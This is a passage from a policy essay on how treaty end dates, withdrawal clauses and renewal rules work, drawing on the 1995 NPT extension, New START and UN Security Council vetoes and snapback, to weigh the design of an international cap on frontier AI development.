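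The essay also explains that an indefinite treaty may be a weak commitment, because a government can easily accept one if the text is vague and requires little change in its behaviour. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements required more of the United States than the permanent International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, although the convention is still in force and the coffee agreements are not. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no end date, but it also has no numerical limits, so its indefinite duration may not show a strong commitment.

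### How often states leave, and on what terms

Most treaties offer a way out other than a fixed term. According to *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016), 70% of the 234 agreements in COIL have a withdrawal clause, and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party temporarily suspend some of its obligations without leaving. Only 13 of the agreements have no end date, no withdrawal clause and no escape clause.

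Few agreements in the sample bind states without any exit. About 70 lack a withdrawal clause, and all but 13 of those have an end date or an escape clause instead. More than half of the agreements are finite and 70% have a withdrawal clause, so at least a fifth must have both. A five-year AI cap that its parties could also leave on notice would therefore be ordinary, while an indefinite cap with no way out would have few precedents.

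Withdrawal terms vary greatly. Huikuri (2023) compares the International Monetary Fund, which any member may leave at any time, with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which allows no withdrawal in its first three years and requires twelve months' notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but it could not do so until November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. The United States rejoined within months under the next president. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

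An AI agreement could use a similar clause to keep inspectors in existing data centres after a state withdraws. That would be far more intrusive than protecting investors, and a government that had decided to race would have a strong reason to refuse entry. The Paris example may be more useful, since a waiting period that outlasts a government gives its successor a chance to reverse the decision to withdraw. This depends on regular changes of government, so it would help more with the United States than with China.

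*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) relates an agreement's withdrawal terms to the problem it is meant to solve, including whether parties have a reason to cheat. Finke used their data to rank the proposed four-month notice period. The ranking shows how usual four months is, but not whether it is long enough for an AI treaty, because notice periods in taxation or trade have no bearing on how quickly a departing state could build dangerous AI.

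Exit is also common in practice. Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal clauses are pervasive but that scholars had largely ignored them. Helfer counted 1,547 denunciations of multilateral treaties registered with the UN Secretary-General between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year, as reported in *La dénonciation des traités* (Couveinhes Matsumoto, 2022). The count does not show how likely a state is to leave, because it does not include the number of treaty memberships that states could have ended.

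Couveinhes Matsumoto warns that a purely formal approach makes today's denunciations look like ordinary examples of a massive and continuous practice. A state can pursue the same legal policy through acts that differ in form, such as denouncing an agreement or refusing to renew it. Helfer's total therefore leaves out exits by non-renewal, which a fixed term makes possible, and comparing withdrawals alone would make fixed-term treaties look more stable than they are.

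The effect of an exit also depends on who leaves. A treaty with 150 parties can lose one without much damage. If the United States or China left an AI cap, the other would have little reason to keep observing it, so a single withdrawal could end the agreement. Other parties sometimes react strongly even to a departure they expect. When France withdrew from NATO's agreement on the status of forces in 1966, its allies had known of the plan but still responded angrily and tried to punish it. Finke relies on this kind of reputational cost to hold an AI agreement together, but this one case shows only that the cost exists, since France left despite it.

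### How few treaties resemble an AI cap

Koremenos reports that COIL includes almost all the major arms control agreements, so the sample contains the closest historical parallels, but there are very few of them. Of the 25 security agreements in the early version, the coders found uncertainty about behaviour in two and an enforcement problem in six. At most two had both problems, which would be central to an AI cap because a state could train a model in secret and gain a great deal by doing so. Two cases are too few to estimate the effect of an end date statistically.

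In the 2016 book, Koremenos also finds that 63% of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. An AI cap would need inspections at least as much as a ban on weapons does, so disarmament agreements are a better guide than the security category as a whole. But narrowing the comparison to them shrinks an already small sample. In the 2019 essay, Koremenos cites arms control between the superpowers as an example of finite agreements that still have strong monitoring. However, one of the superpower agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, had no end date.

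The datasets also don't give the chance of renewal, the most important number in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The COIL coders worked from the texts, so they could record whether an agreement allowed an extension but not whether the parties extended it. Koremenos observes that many finite agreements have successors but doesn't give a rate. Even a high rate for commodity agreements would be little evidence that two rivals would renew an AI agreement when they might each expect to win a race once the limits expired.

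COIL also includes only agreements that exist, so it omits negotiations that failed because one government insisted on an end date and another refused. It therefore cannot directly test Koremenos's strongest claim, that an end date can make an agreement possible when a permanent one would fail. For this claim she relies partly on case studies, including the negotiation of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose parties accepted a 25-year term in 1968 and extended it indefinitely in 1995.

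## Case evidence: extension by consent, by majority vote and by automatic rollover

Treaty texts show whether the parties may extend an agreement, but only individual cases show what governments do when it is due to expire. Negotiators have used three rules for extension: the consent of every party, a majority vote, and automatic rollover. Most of the cases come from arms control, where governments had military reasons to want the limits to end, and none involved a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

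### Mutual consent: New START

New START (2010), a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side's deployed long-range nuclear warheads at 1,550. It had a ten-year term, which the two governments could jointly extend by up to five years. They extended it for the full five on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired and two weeks after Joe Biden became president, as Reif and Bugos (2021) reported in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. The extension expired in February 2026, and the United States had not responded to a Russian proposal that both sides observe the limits for one more year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

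The treaty would lapse unless both governments agreed to extend it, so either could end the limits by doing nothing. The extension clause allowed one extension, which was easy for the United States because the president did not need a new Senate vote. Any longer extension would have required an amendment, ratified like the treaty itself. An AI agreement with the same clause would be easy to renew once and very hard to renew again.

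### Why some states refused an unlimited non-proliferation treaty

The fullest evidence on majority voting comes from the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. It also requires all parties, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

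The United States and the Soviet Union, the two main drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration that allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. Graham (1989), in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, traced how this proposal failed. Graham was general counsel of the US arms control agency but wrote in a personal capacity.

Italy's delegate warned that future generations would live with very different technology, and that an "iron corset" which could not adjust to history might burst. The Swiss government thought nuclear science was moving too fast and too unpredictably for an unlimited commitment. It wanted a fixed term followed by a conference to decide on renewal, which would give the nuclear powers time to limit their own weapons. If they failed, the Swiss argued, states without nuclear weapons could not be expected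 to bind themselves indefinitely. West Germany also objected, while Canada supported the American position. According to Graham, the objectors wanted to remain free to run nuclear programmes outside the treaty, and even to acquire nuclear weapons if circumstances changed, without invoking the withdrawal clause.

Governments would probably raise both Swiss arguments against a permanent AI cap. AI changes faster than nuclear science did in the 1960s, and a country far behind the leaders might ask what the leaders were giving up in return for its restraint.

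Graham also describes two drawbacks of a plain end date. The parties might have had to face all the political difficulties of the first negotiation again, and each would have felt pressure to prepare to obtain nuclear weapons as soon as the treaty ended. Finke expects AI developers to prepare for the end of a cap in the same way. Egypt, which favoured unlimited duration, said in February 1968 that it would accept a compromise only if it could not end the treaty after twenty-five years.

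### What Article X(2) allowed

On 18 January 1968, the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the negotiations presented the compromise that became Article X(2) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Twenty-five years after the treaty came into force, a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

A majority that wanted to end the treaty could not let it lapse immediately and could only extend it for one more period, after which it would expire. Graham thought even a one-week extension would have been technically acceptable, although contrary to the spirit of the clause. The plural "periods" also allowed a series of terms, with the parties meeting before each new one to confirm that the treaty was working.

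The NPT's extension rule required a majority of all parties, not just of those attending. *The NPT Extension Conference*, a workshop paper written before the event, calculated that if the treaty had 165 parties, any option would need 83 votes regardless of turnout. A government that stayed away would in effect vote against every option. If the governments that attended split among three options, none might reach a majority. In *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, one expert recalls that a relatively small group of opponents could have blocked any proposal.

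The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify what would have happened if its parties had not decided on an extension in 1995. Graham argued that the treaty would continue indefinitely until a majority decided otherwise, citing Egypt's condition and the State Department's explanations to the Senate in 1968. Others spoke as if it would lapse by default. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India, which had not joined the treaty, told the United Nations in 1988 that it would expire in 1995, and Nigeria, a party, used the same word. An earlier book by George Fischer called the text ambiguous and concluded that a majority could end the treaty after twenty-five years. Graham's reading fits the history of the negotiations better, but Graham worked for a government that wanted the treaty to last. No court or conference settled the question, because the parties decided in time.

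Graham also argued that the conference could choose only the length of the extension, not attach new conditions to it. A binding condition would have required an amendment, which needed the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each nuclear-weapon state could therefore veto a binding disarmament timetable, but not the extension. States that wanted disarmament could still refuse to vote for a long extension.

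### Concessions before the conference

The United States, its allies and Russia wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and without conditions, and lobbied governments around the world for several years. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, were reluctant because the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Malaysia's delegate told the 1995 conference that the two largest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads between them, up from 38,700 in 1970.

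*The Politics of NPT Extension*, written shortly before the conference, considered a consensus unlikely. It found growing support for a fixed extension of twenty-five years, but a simple majority for indefinite extension seemed achievable if the United States and its allies kept up their diplomatic effort. A two-thirds majority was possible if the nuclear-weapon states first made significant progress on arms control.

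*Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) describes several concessions that followed. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided over the conference. In the talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, the United States gave up its demand for a right to leave after ten years, and Britain and France stopped insisting on a right to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April 1995, six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances for states without nuclear weapons, though these were not the legally binding guarantees that the Non-Aligned Movement had demanded. Dhanapala saw no significant movement on most other issues, including developing countries' requests for more help with nuclear medicine and agriculture, and concluded that the nuclear powers had adopted a "lowest cost strategy".

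### The decision of May 1995

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May, and 175 of the 178 parties attended. An option needed 90 votes to win. By the deadline for proposals on 5 May, the delegations had submitted three drafts:

- Canada proposed an unconditional, indefinite extension. According to the list in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995), 103 states sponsored it at first and eight more joined later. They included Italy, Switzerland and Germany, which had resisted unlimited duration in the 1960s.
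- Mexico proposed an indefinite extension together with a set of disarmament goals.
- Indonesia and ten other states, later joined by three more, proposed a series of 25-year terms.

With 111 sponsors, the Canadian draft seemed certain to win an open vote. A secret vote was harder to predict, because 22 defections would have left the draft with 89 votes unless other states supported it. The non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot because they feared pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted governments to vote by name. The parties did not settle the voting method in nearly two years of preparatory meetings or during the conference. Dhanapala was also unsure of the outcome because Mexico's draft appealed to many of Canada's sponsors, and the rules required a simultaneous vote on all the drafts.

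Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote because he thought a divided decision on such an important treaty would suggest that its members lacked confidence in it. On 19 April, South Africa's foreign minister offered a way to do this, supporting indefinite extension but also proposing a stronger review process and a statement of principles for judging whether states kept their promises. A meeting of the Non-Aligned Movement in Bandung, Indonesia, then ended without a common position, which weakened the opposition to indefinite extension.

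Dhanapala negotiated the final package with delegates from about twenty-five countries, who reported back to their political groups. One draft stated that the parties decided "by consensus" that a majority favoured indefinite extension, but Dhanapala removed the words after some governments objected. The final text states that since a majority exists, the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell 2020) describes this as a consensus that a majority existed. The conference adopted the text on 11 May without a vote.

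Several governments then put their objections on record (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995). Malaysia denied that there was any consensus and, like Nigeria, believed that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Egypt and Syria refused to support the extension while Israel remained outside the treaty. Jordan still preferred Indonesia's plan but accepted the majority's wishes.

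None of these five governments left the treaty, and their obligations also became permanent. The extension bound the objectors because they had accepted Article X(2) when they joined, whereas an ordinary amendment would not have bound them. A majority can therefore lengthen a reluctant state's commitment if the treaty contains the rule from the start. The objectors could still use the withdrawal clause, though the rule made leaving more conspicuous.

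### What the supporters of permanence gave in return

The package contained two decisions besides the extension. The first strengthened the review process. The parties had already held a review conference every five years, and two of the first four had failed to agree on a final declaration. They now added preparatory meetings of about ten working days in each of the three years before a conference. These meetings were to cover how to carry out the treaty as well as procedure. Future conferences were to review past progress and identify where the parties should make more.

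The second decision contained the principles and objectives. The only one with a date was a complete ban on nuclear tests, due by the end of 1996. The decision also called for negotiations to start immediately on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, for a "determined pursuit" by the nuclear-weapon states of reductions, with elimination as the ultimate goal, and for all remaining states to join the treaty.

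The last concession concerned the Middle East. Egypt had told the United States in 1994 that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel first took a concrete step towards joining the treaty. Fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution that named Israel, and the delegations could not agree on it. Dhanapala then asked the United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, to sponsor a version that did not name Israel. The new version called on all states in the region to join the treaty and to work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Dhanapala believed this resolution was necessary for the conference to adopt the extension without a vote.

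The supporters of indefinite extension already had more sponsors than the number of votes they needed, so they made these last concessions largely to avoid a formal vote. A strict majority rule gives no bargaining power to a government whose vote is not needed, but Egypt had some because the majority also wanted the appearance of unanimity. A majority of the parties to an AI agreement might want it too, since a government can more easily withdraw from an agreement it has openly voted against.

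Dhanapala called the review process and the principles "politically binding" and the extension legally binding. Iran's delegate described the result as a "conditional indefinite extension", while Canada's spoke of "permanence with accountability". But the operative sentence of the extension contains no condition, and if Graham's reading was right, the parties could not have added one without amending the treaty.

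### What the deadline was worth

One view is that the deadline produced concessions that years of review had not. A dispute over a complete test ban kept the parties from agreeing on a final declaration at the 1990 review conference. By April 1995, three nuclear-weapon states had dropped their most contested demands in the test ban talks. The end of the Cold War explains part of the change, and Dhanapala notes that the United States had been moving towards a test ban for several years. The security assurances are stronger evidence of the deadline's effect, because the Security Council adopted them only six days before the conference, when governments seeking votes had reason to hurry. Dhanapala also credits the non-aligned states, whose demand for 25-year terms failed, with making the package possible.

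The objectors thought the parties had given away their leverage. Malaysia's delegate said indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states a "carte blanche", and Nigeria's argued that it removed the urge to negotiate quickly on disarmament. Later events gave this view some support. The decision on principles had asked the nuclear-weapon states to exercise "utmost restraint" on testing, but France and China carried out nuclear tests shortly after the conference. States completed the test ban treaty in 1996, as promised, but it has never come into force. There is still no treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and no nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The parties could criticise these failures at later review conferences, but they could no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

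Both views are partly right. The deadline mainly affected what governments could deliver before the vote, such as a Security Council resolution or a change in their negotiating position. It had much less effect on promises for later years, which nobody could enforce. Parties to an AI agreement that want something in exchange for an extension, such as wider access for inspectors or shared safety research, should therefore ask for it before they vote.

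It is harder to say how much leverage the objectors lost. Under Indonesia's draft, the next decision would have come in 2020, and a date twenty-five years away puts little pressure on anyone. Malaysia's delegate admitted that the plan would "in effect" have provided indefinite extension, though with a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers at the end of each term. A single fixed term would have put more pressure on the nuclear powers but could also have ended the treaty, and one expert at the PIR Center calls it a "death sentence". A lapse would also have hurt states without nuclear weapons by freeing their neighbours to acquire the bomb, so a threat to let the treaty expire was not entirely credible.

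The extension also hurt the conference's review of the treaty's record. Dhanapala spent most of his time on the extension and left the review to committees, which could not agree on a final declaration. He blames a lack of time and the attention that the extension took up. An AI agreement with a renewal conference every few years could have the same trouble, particularly if delegates also had to assess inspections and revise the cap there.

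The analogy with AI is weakest on who wanted the treaty to continue. In 1995 the strongest states did, because it mostly restrained others, so weaker states could demand something in return for their votes. A cap on frontier AI would restrain the leading developers most, so the United States or China might be reluctant to extend it, and a deadline would give that country leverage over everyone else. The 1995 case fits better if a few states keep advanced capabilities that they deny to the rest. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, for example, ordinary members would accept limits that the United States and China control. A vote on extension would give those members some influence over the two governments, which they would otherwise lack.

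### Automatic rollover

The Treaty of Good-Neighbourliness and Friendly Cooperation, which China and Russia signed in 2001, has a term of twenty years. Under Article 25, it then renews automatically for five years at a time unless one party gives written notice at least a year before the term ends. Presidents Putin and Xi announced the first five-year extension in June 2021, but the clause did not require them to do anything. The treaty sets out broad principles of cooperation and contains no numerical limits like those of New START. Neither government had much reason to leave, so the case shows that automatic renewal works smoothly when nobody objects.

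The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Finke considers it relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist, including the size of future ships and the calibre of their guns. The treaty was set to run until 31 December 1936 and then continue automatically, but any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired on the earliest possible date.

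The rollover did not keep the naval limits in force once Japan decided to leave, but it required Japan to give two years' notice, so the other navies had time to plan. The United States let New START end in 2026 without having to give any notice. For an AI cap, two years' notice might be too long, because the cap would stay in force while the departing state openly prepared for its end. With no notice, however, the other parties would learn that the cap was ending only when it did.

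Two proposals from the history of the non-proliferation treaty show how automatic rollover can work among many parties. In October 1967, Italy proposed that the treaty last for a set number of years and then renew itself for the same period. A government could leave at the end of a term with six months' notice, and the treaty would continue for the others. Indonesia's 1995 draft would have renewed the treaty every twenty-five years unless the parties voted against it, so a government that wanted to be free of the treaty at the end of a term would have needed the support of others.

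Under their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, the United States and Britain exchange nuclear weapons information, material and equipment. Article III *bis*, which covers transfers of material and equipment, had an end date, so the two governments had to amend the agreement each time they wanted to continue those transfers. In 2014 they extended the article for another ten years, and in 2024 they removed the end date.

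This sequence fits Koremenos's account of fixed terms that lead to a permanent agreement. But the two countries are close allies and both benefit from the exchanges, so neither was likely to use a renewal to leave. The case offers little reassurance about rivals that limit each other. It does suggest that repeated renewal can become a burden even for governments that never doubt the result, which would be a poor reason for an AI cap to lapse.

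### Who can stop a treaty from continuing

The table compares the treaties and the two proposals by what happens if the parties do nothing and by who can prevent a further term.

| Rule | Example | If the parties do nothing | Who can prevent a further term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | New START | Lapses | Either party, by silence |
| Majority vote | Non-proliferation treaty, 1995 | Not stated | No single party; a majority could only set a later end date |
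| Rollover that one party can stop | China-Russia treaty; Washington Naval Treaty | Continues | Any party, with one or two years' notice |
| Rollover with individual exit | Italy's 1967 proposal | Continues | Nobody, but each party may leave at the end of a term |
| Rollover unless the parties vote against it | Indonesia's 1995 proposal | Continues | The parties together, by a vote |

If the United States and China were the only parties to an AI cap, a majority vote would be the same as mutual consent, since a majority of two is two. They would have to choose whether the cap ended or continued if neither government acted. Either government could prevent another term under both rules, but under a rollover it would have to object in writing before the deadline and accept the blame. A government that cared little about the blame would object anyway, as Japan did.

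With ten parties, the rules differ more. One state could end the cap alone under mutual consent or the Washington Naval Treaty's rule, but under Indonesia's rule it would need enough allies to win a vote. That might not help the other nine much if the objector were one of the two leading AI states, because it could still use the withdrawal clause and the cap would mean little without it. A majority rule protects a treaty best against objections from states the treaty can work without.

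Negotiators could require the majority to include both the United States and China. This would reassure the two governments that nobody could outvote them, but it would also give each of them a veto again. If the parties had to vote to continue the cap, either state could end it by voting no, whereas a vote to terminate the cap would need both states' agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could become permanent without revision partly because its main obligation, a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, does not weaken as technology improves. A fixed compute cap becomes less effective over time, so an AI treaty would need a separate way to lower the cap even if the treaty rolled over automatically.

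## Case evidence: blocking the renewal of Security Council mandates

If the United States and China each had a veto over an AI cap, either could end a fixed-term cap by blocking its renewal, or keep an indefinite cap in force by blocking its termination. Five states have held such a veto in the United Nations Security Council since 1946. The Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, and it can appoint experts to check whether governments comply. Some of these measures have had an end date and others have been open-ended, so the Council's record shows what a veto does in each case.

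### Nine votes and no veto

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a non-procedural decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*).

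A permanent member can veto a Security Council resolution whether it creates, renews or ends a measure. Suppose fourteen members want to lift sanctions that have no end date. The United States can keep the sanctions in force by vetoing the resolution. If the sanctions instead expire after one year, Russia can end them by vetoing their renewal, even if the other fourteen members want to keep them. In both cases one government prevails over fourteen others because it wants the outcome that follows when the Council adopts nothing.

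Vetoes have become more common, which makes any measure that needs renewal less secure. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent group Security Council Report, permanent members cast 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years.

### Iraq and the turn to time limits

The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. Once the Gulf War was over, the United States could prevent the Council from easing them, even if every other member wanted to. The sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

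In 1993 the law professor David Caron used the term "reverse veto" for a veto that stops the Council from undoing something it has already done. Galbraith notes that the reverse veto helps the state that most favours the existing measure, especially if that state also controls how the measure works in practice. It can also make members reluctant to vote for a measure, because they may never be able to end it.

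Caron proposed that each resolution set its own voting rule for termination, so that a large majority could end it and no permanent member could block the decision. With a threshold of twelve of the fifteen votes, for example, the Council could have lifted the Iraq sanctions despite American opposition. Caron expected that under such a rule the Council would adopt measures more readily and the elected members would gain influence.

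The Council turned to time limits instead. In May 2000, during the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, *Security Council resolution 1298 (2000) on the situation between Eritrea and Ethiopia* banned arms sales to both countries for one year. It was the Council's first sanctions measure with an end date, so ending the embargo required no vote. Arms Control Today's *UN Lifts Arms Embargo on Ethiopia, Eritrea* reported that the Council let it expire the following May because the two countries had reached a peace settlement, and warned that it would act if fighting resumed.

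In March 2001 the Council limited certain sanctions against Liberia to one year and indicated that it would consider Liberia's compliance when deciding whether to extend them. Galbraith doubts that anyone could enforce such a standard. Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, described the change as the end of unlimited sanctions. That was premature, because from 2006 the Council imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea without an end date.

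A time limit shifts the advantage from a measure's strongest supporter to its strongest opponent. If the Iraq sanctions had needed yearly renewal, France, Russia or China could have ended them alone by vetoing a renewal. The United States would have had to offer something in return for each extension or accept weaker sanctions.

### The investigators of chemical attacks in Syria

In 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to determine who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The United Nations ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. Its mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017.

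Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed a renewal on 24 October. Eleven members voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the investigators' results. Arms Control Today's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that the investigators then blamed the Syrian government for a major sarin attack.

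On 16 November the Council voted on two rival drafts, each extending the mandate for twelve months. Russia vetoed the American draft, UN News reported in *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The other draft, which Bolivia proposed and Russia supported, received four votes in favour and seven against, so it failed without a veto. Both sides had proposed keeping the investigators but could not agree on the terms.

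Japan then asked for the mandate to be extended by thirty days. Its delegate said members needed time for further discussion, according to the United Nations record of the meeting on 17 November. Malaysiakini reported that twelve members voted for the extension, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China abstained. The mandate expired that day.

Japan's proposal failed because a short extension needed nine votes and could be vetoed, just like a long one. An AI agreement would face the same problem if its parties relied on a short extension when talks failed. Finke's optional two-year extension, for example, would also need the parties' agreement. Negotiators could avoid this by stating in the original text that the cap continues for a set period whenever talks fail.

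The end date also let Russia see what the investigators found before making its final decision on renewing their mandate. Galbraith counts this influence as a benefit in other settings, because people who want a new mandate have a reason to listen to the permanent members' concerns. But inspectors who must report whether a permanent member or its ally has broken the rules need protection from that influence. AI inspectors with a two-year mandate would know that an unwelcome report on an American or Chinese laboratory could lead that country to block renewal.

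### North Korea: one measure with an end date and one without

The sanctions on North Korea offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The Council first imposed them in 2006, in response to the country's nuclear programme, and they have no end date. In 2009 the Council added a panel of eight experts to assess how well governments were applying them, under a mandate that needed regular renewal. According to the American representative, quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the Council renewed the mandate unanimously for fourteen years.

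The United States circulated a draft of the next renewal in February 2024. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations. Russia asked for a clause that would make the sanctions themselves expire every year unless the Council renewed them. China wanted the panel to report less often, and only after the Council's sanctions committee, which includes every Council member, had endorsed its report. Most other members opposed these changes.

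The United States offered some concessions. The panel's midterm report would become confidential, and the committee would brief the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. The draft also stated that the Council was prepared to review, by 30 April 2025, whether the sanctions were still appropriate. A review would have let Russia argue for lighter sanctions, but the existing sanctions would have continued if the members disagreed. Russia and China objected to the text.

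On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korean sanctions panel's mandate, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel ended on 30 April. The sanctions committee continued its work, and every state still had a legal duty to apply the sanctions, as Davenport (2024) reported in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

Russia opposed both the panel and the sanctions as they stood. It called the panel biased and the sanctions "detached from reality". Both measures concerned the same country, and the same fifteen governments could vote on them. The panel had an end date, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing its renewal. The sanctions had none, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed their repeal.

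Russia's request for a yearly expiry shows that it understood this difference. If the other members had accepted, they could have kept the panel for another year, but Russia would have gained the power to end all the sanctions in 2025. South Korea's delegate called the condition "completely unacceptable", and the Council lost the panel. When one member demands an end date for an open-ended measure in return for renewing another, the others may have to accept the end date or lose the measure that needs renewal.

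The comparison is imperfect because Russia had a particular reason to dislike the panel, which the American representative said had begun to report on Russian violations of Council resolutions. Even if Russia had been able to end the sanctions, it might have objected to them less than to the panel. The panel and the sanctions also do different things, so ending the panel may have damaged Russia's reputation less than ending the sanctions would have.

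The sanctions also stayed in force without being fully obeyed. Davenport reported that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons, including ballistic missiles, although the sanctions prohibit North Korea from exporting arms. A reverse veto keeps a legal duty in force, but it cannot make a permanent member comply or help the Council update the measure. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the sanctions after new missile tests, so the Council could neither strengthen nor repeal them. The same deadlock would do more damage to an AI cap, which becomes looser every year that nobody lowers it.

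In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work outside the United Nations. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The eleven governments did not need the Council's permission, because much of the old panel's work was analysing information that governments sent it. But the new team includes neither Russia nor China, so its reports carry less weight with states that distrust the West.

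Other governments could only partly replace AI inspectors in this way. They could still watch for new data centres by satellite, estimate chip sales and share intelligence, but they could not enter a data centre, examine its records or test a model without the host state's consent. The duty to admit inspectors therefore needs an open-ended default even more than the North Korea panel did.

### Resolution 2231: turning the default round

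In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. In return, the Security Council would lift its sanctions on Iran. If Iran later broke the agreement, the Council could vote to impose new sanctions, but Russia or China might veto them. The governments most concerned about Iran did not want to depend on that vote.

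The negotiators solved this problem with a clause in Security Council resolution 2231. It works as follows:

1. A state that took part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council has thirty days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions return automatically.

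Any permanent member can veto the resolution in the second step, including the one that sent the notice. For example, France could notify the Council and then veto the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions would return even if the other fourteen members objected. Politicians call the clause a "snapback". Galbraith calls it a trigger termination because it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution.

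Galbraith divides a trigger termination into three parts: who can use it, by what standard, and how fast it takes effect. Under resolution 2231, any participating state can use the trigger if it believes there is significant non-performance, and termination takes effect after thirty days. The underlying agreement also asked the complaining state to go through a dispute procedure of up to 35 days first, so the full process would normally take at least 65 days.

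Other clauses of this type have had stricter conditions. In 1995 the Council decided that certain sanctions on the former Yugoslavia would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. The Secretary-General had no discretion, because anyone could see whether the three governments had signed. Resolution 2231 gave a single government far more freedom, because it only had to believe that another state had not met its commitments.

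Galbraith considers that standard just strict enough to be lawful, provided the government believes in good faith that it has been met. The Council could raise one requirement and relax another. For example, one clause might let the Secretary-General act with broad discretion within a week, while another might let any two permanent members act on a specific standard within two months. Galbraith thinks the two clauses would be about equally easy to use, but that other states would accept the Secretary-General's decision more readily.

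If nobody used the clause within ten years, it and the resolution would expire in October 2025, and the old sanctions would end permanently. A government with doubts about Iran could therefore wait most of the decade before using the clause, but no longer.

### How the trigger worked in 2020 and 2025

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, the Council's president declined to act, and most governments acted as if nothing had changed. The resolution had no rule on whether a state that left the agreement kept the right to trigger the clause.

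France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the Iran nuclear deal, invoked the clause by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the resolution was due to expire. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran met certain conditions. Galbraith had expected such a clause to give governments this kind of bargaining power, but also expected them to use it rarely because of the political cost. The three governments waited until the last weeks in which a notification could still take effect.

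The Council voted on 19 September on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so neither was defeated by a veto. Security Council Report lists four vetoes in 2025, none of them on Iran. If nine members had voted to keep the sanctions lifted, France, Britain or the United States could still have vetoed the resolution. The sanctions would return by default if no resolution passed, so the three European governments could get the result they wanted however the elected members voted.

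Russia and China, two of the Council's permanent members, could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could refuse to recognise them. Together with Iran, they argued that the European notice was invalid and that resolution 2231 had expired in October. Galbraith had anticipated this in 2015, writing that other states might have grounds to ignore a notice that was not sent in good faith. The clause determined what would happen in the Council, but it did not ensure that Russia and China would apply the sanctions.

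### Would a council of AI powers behave the same way?

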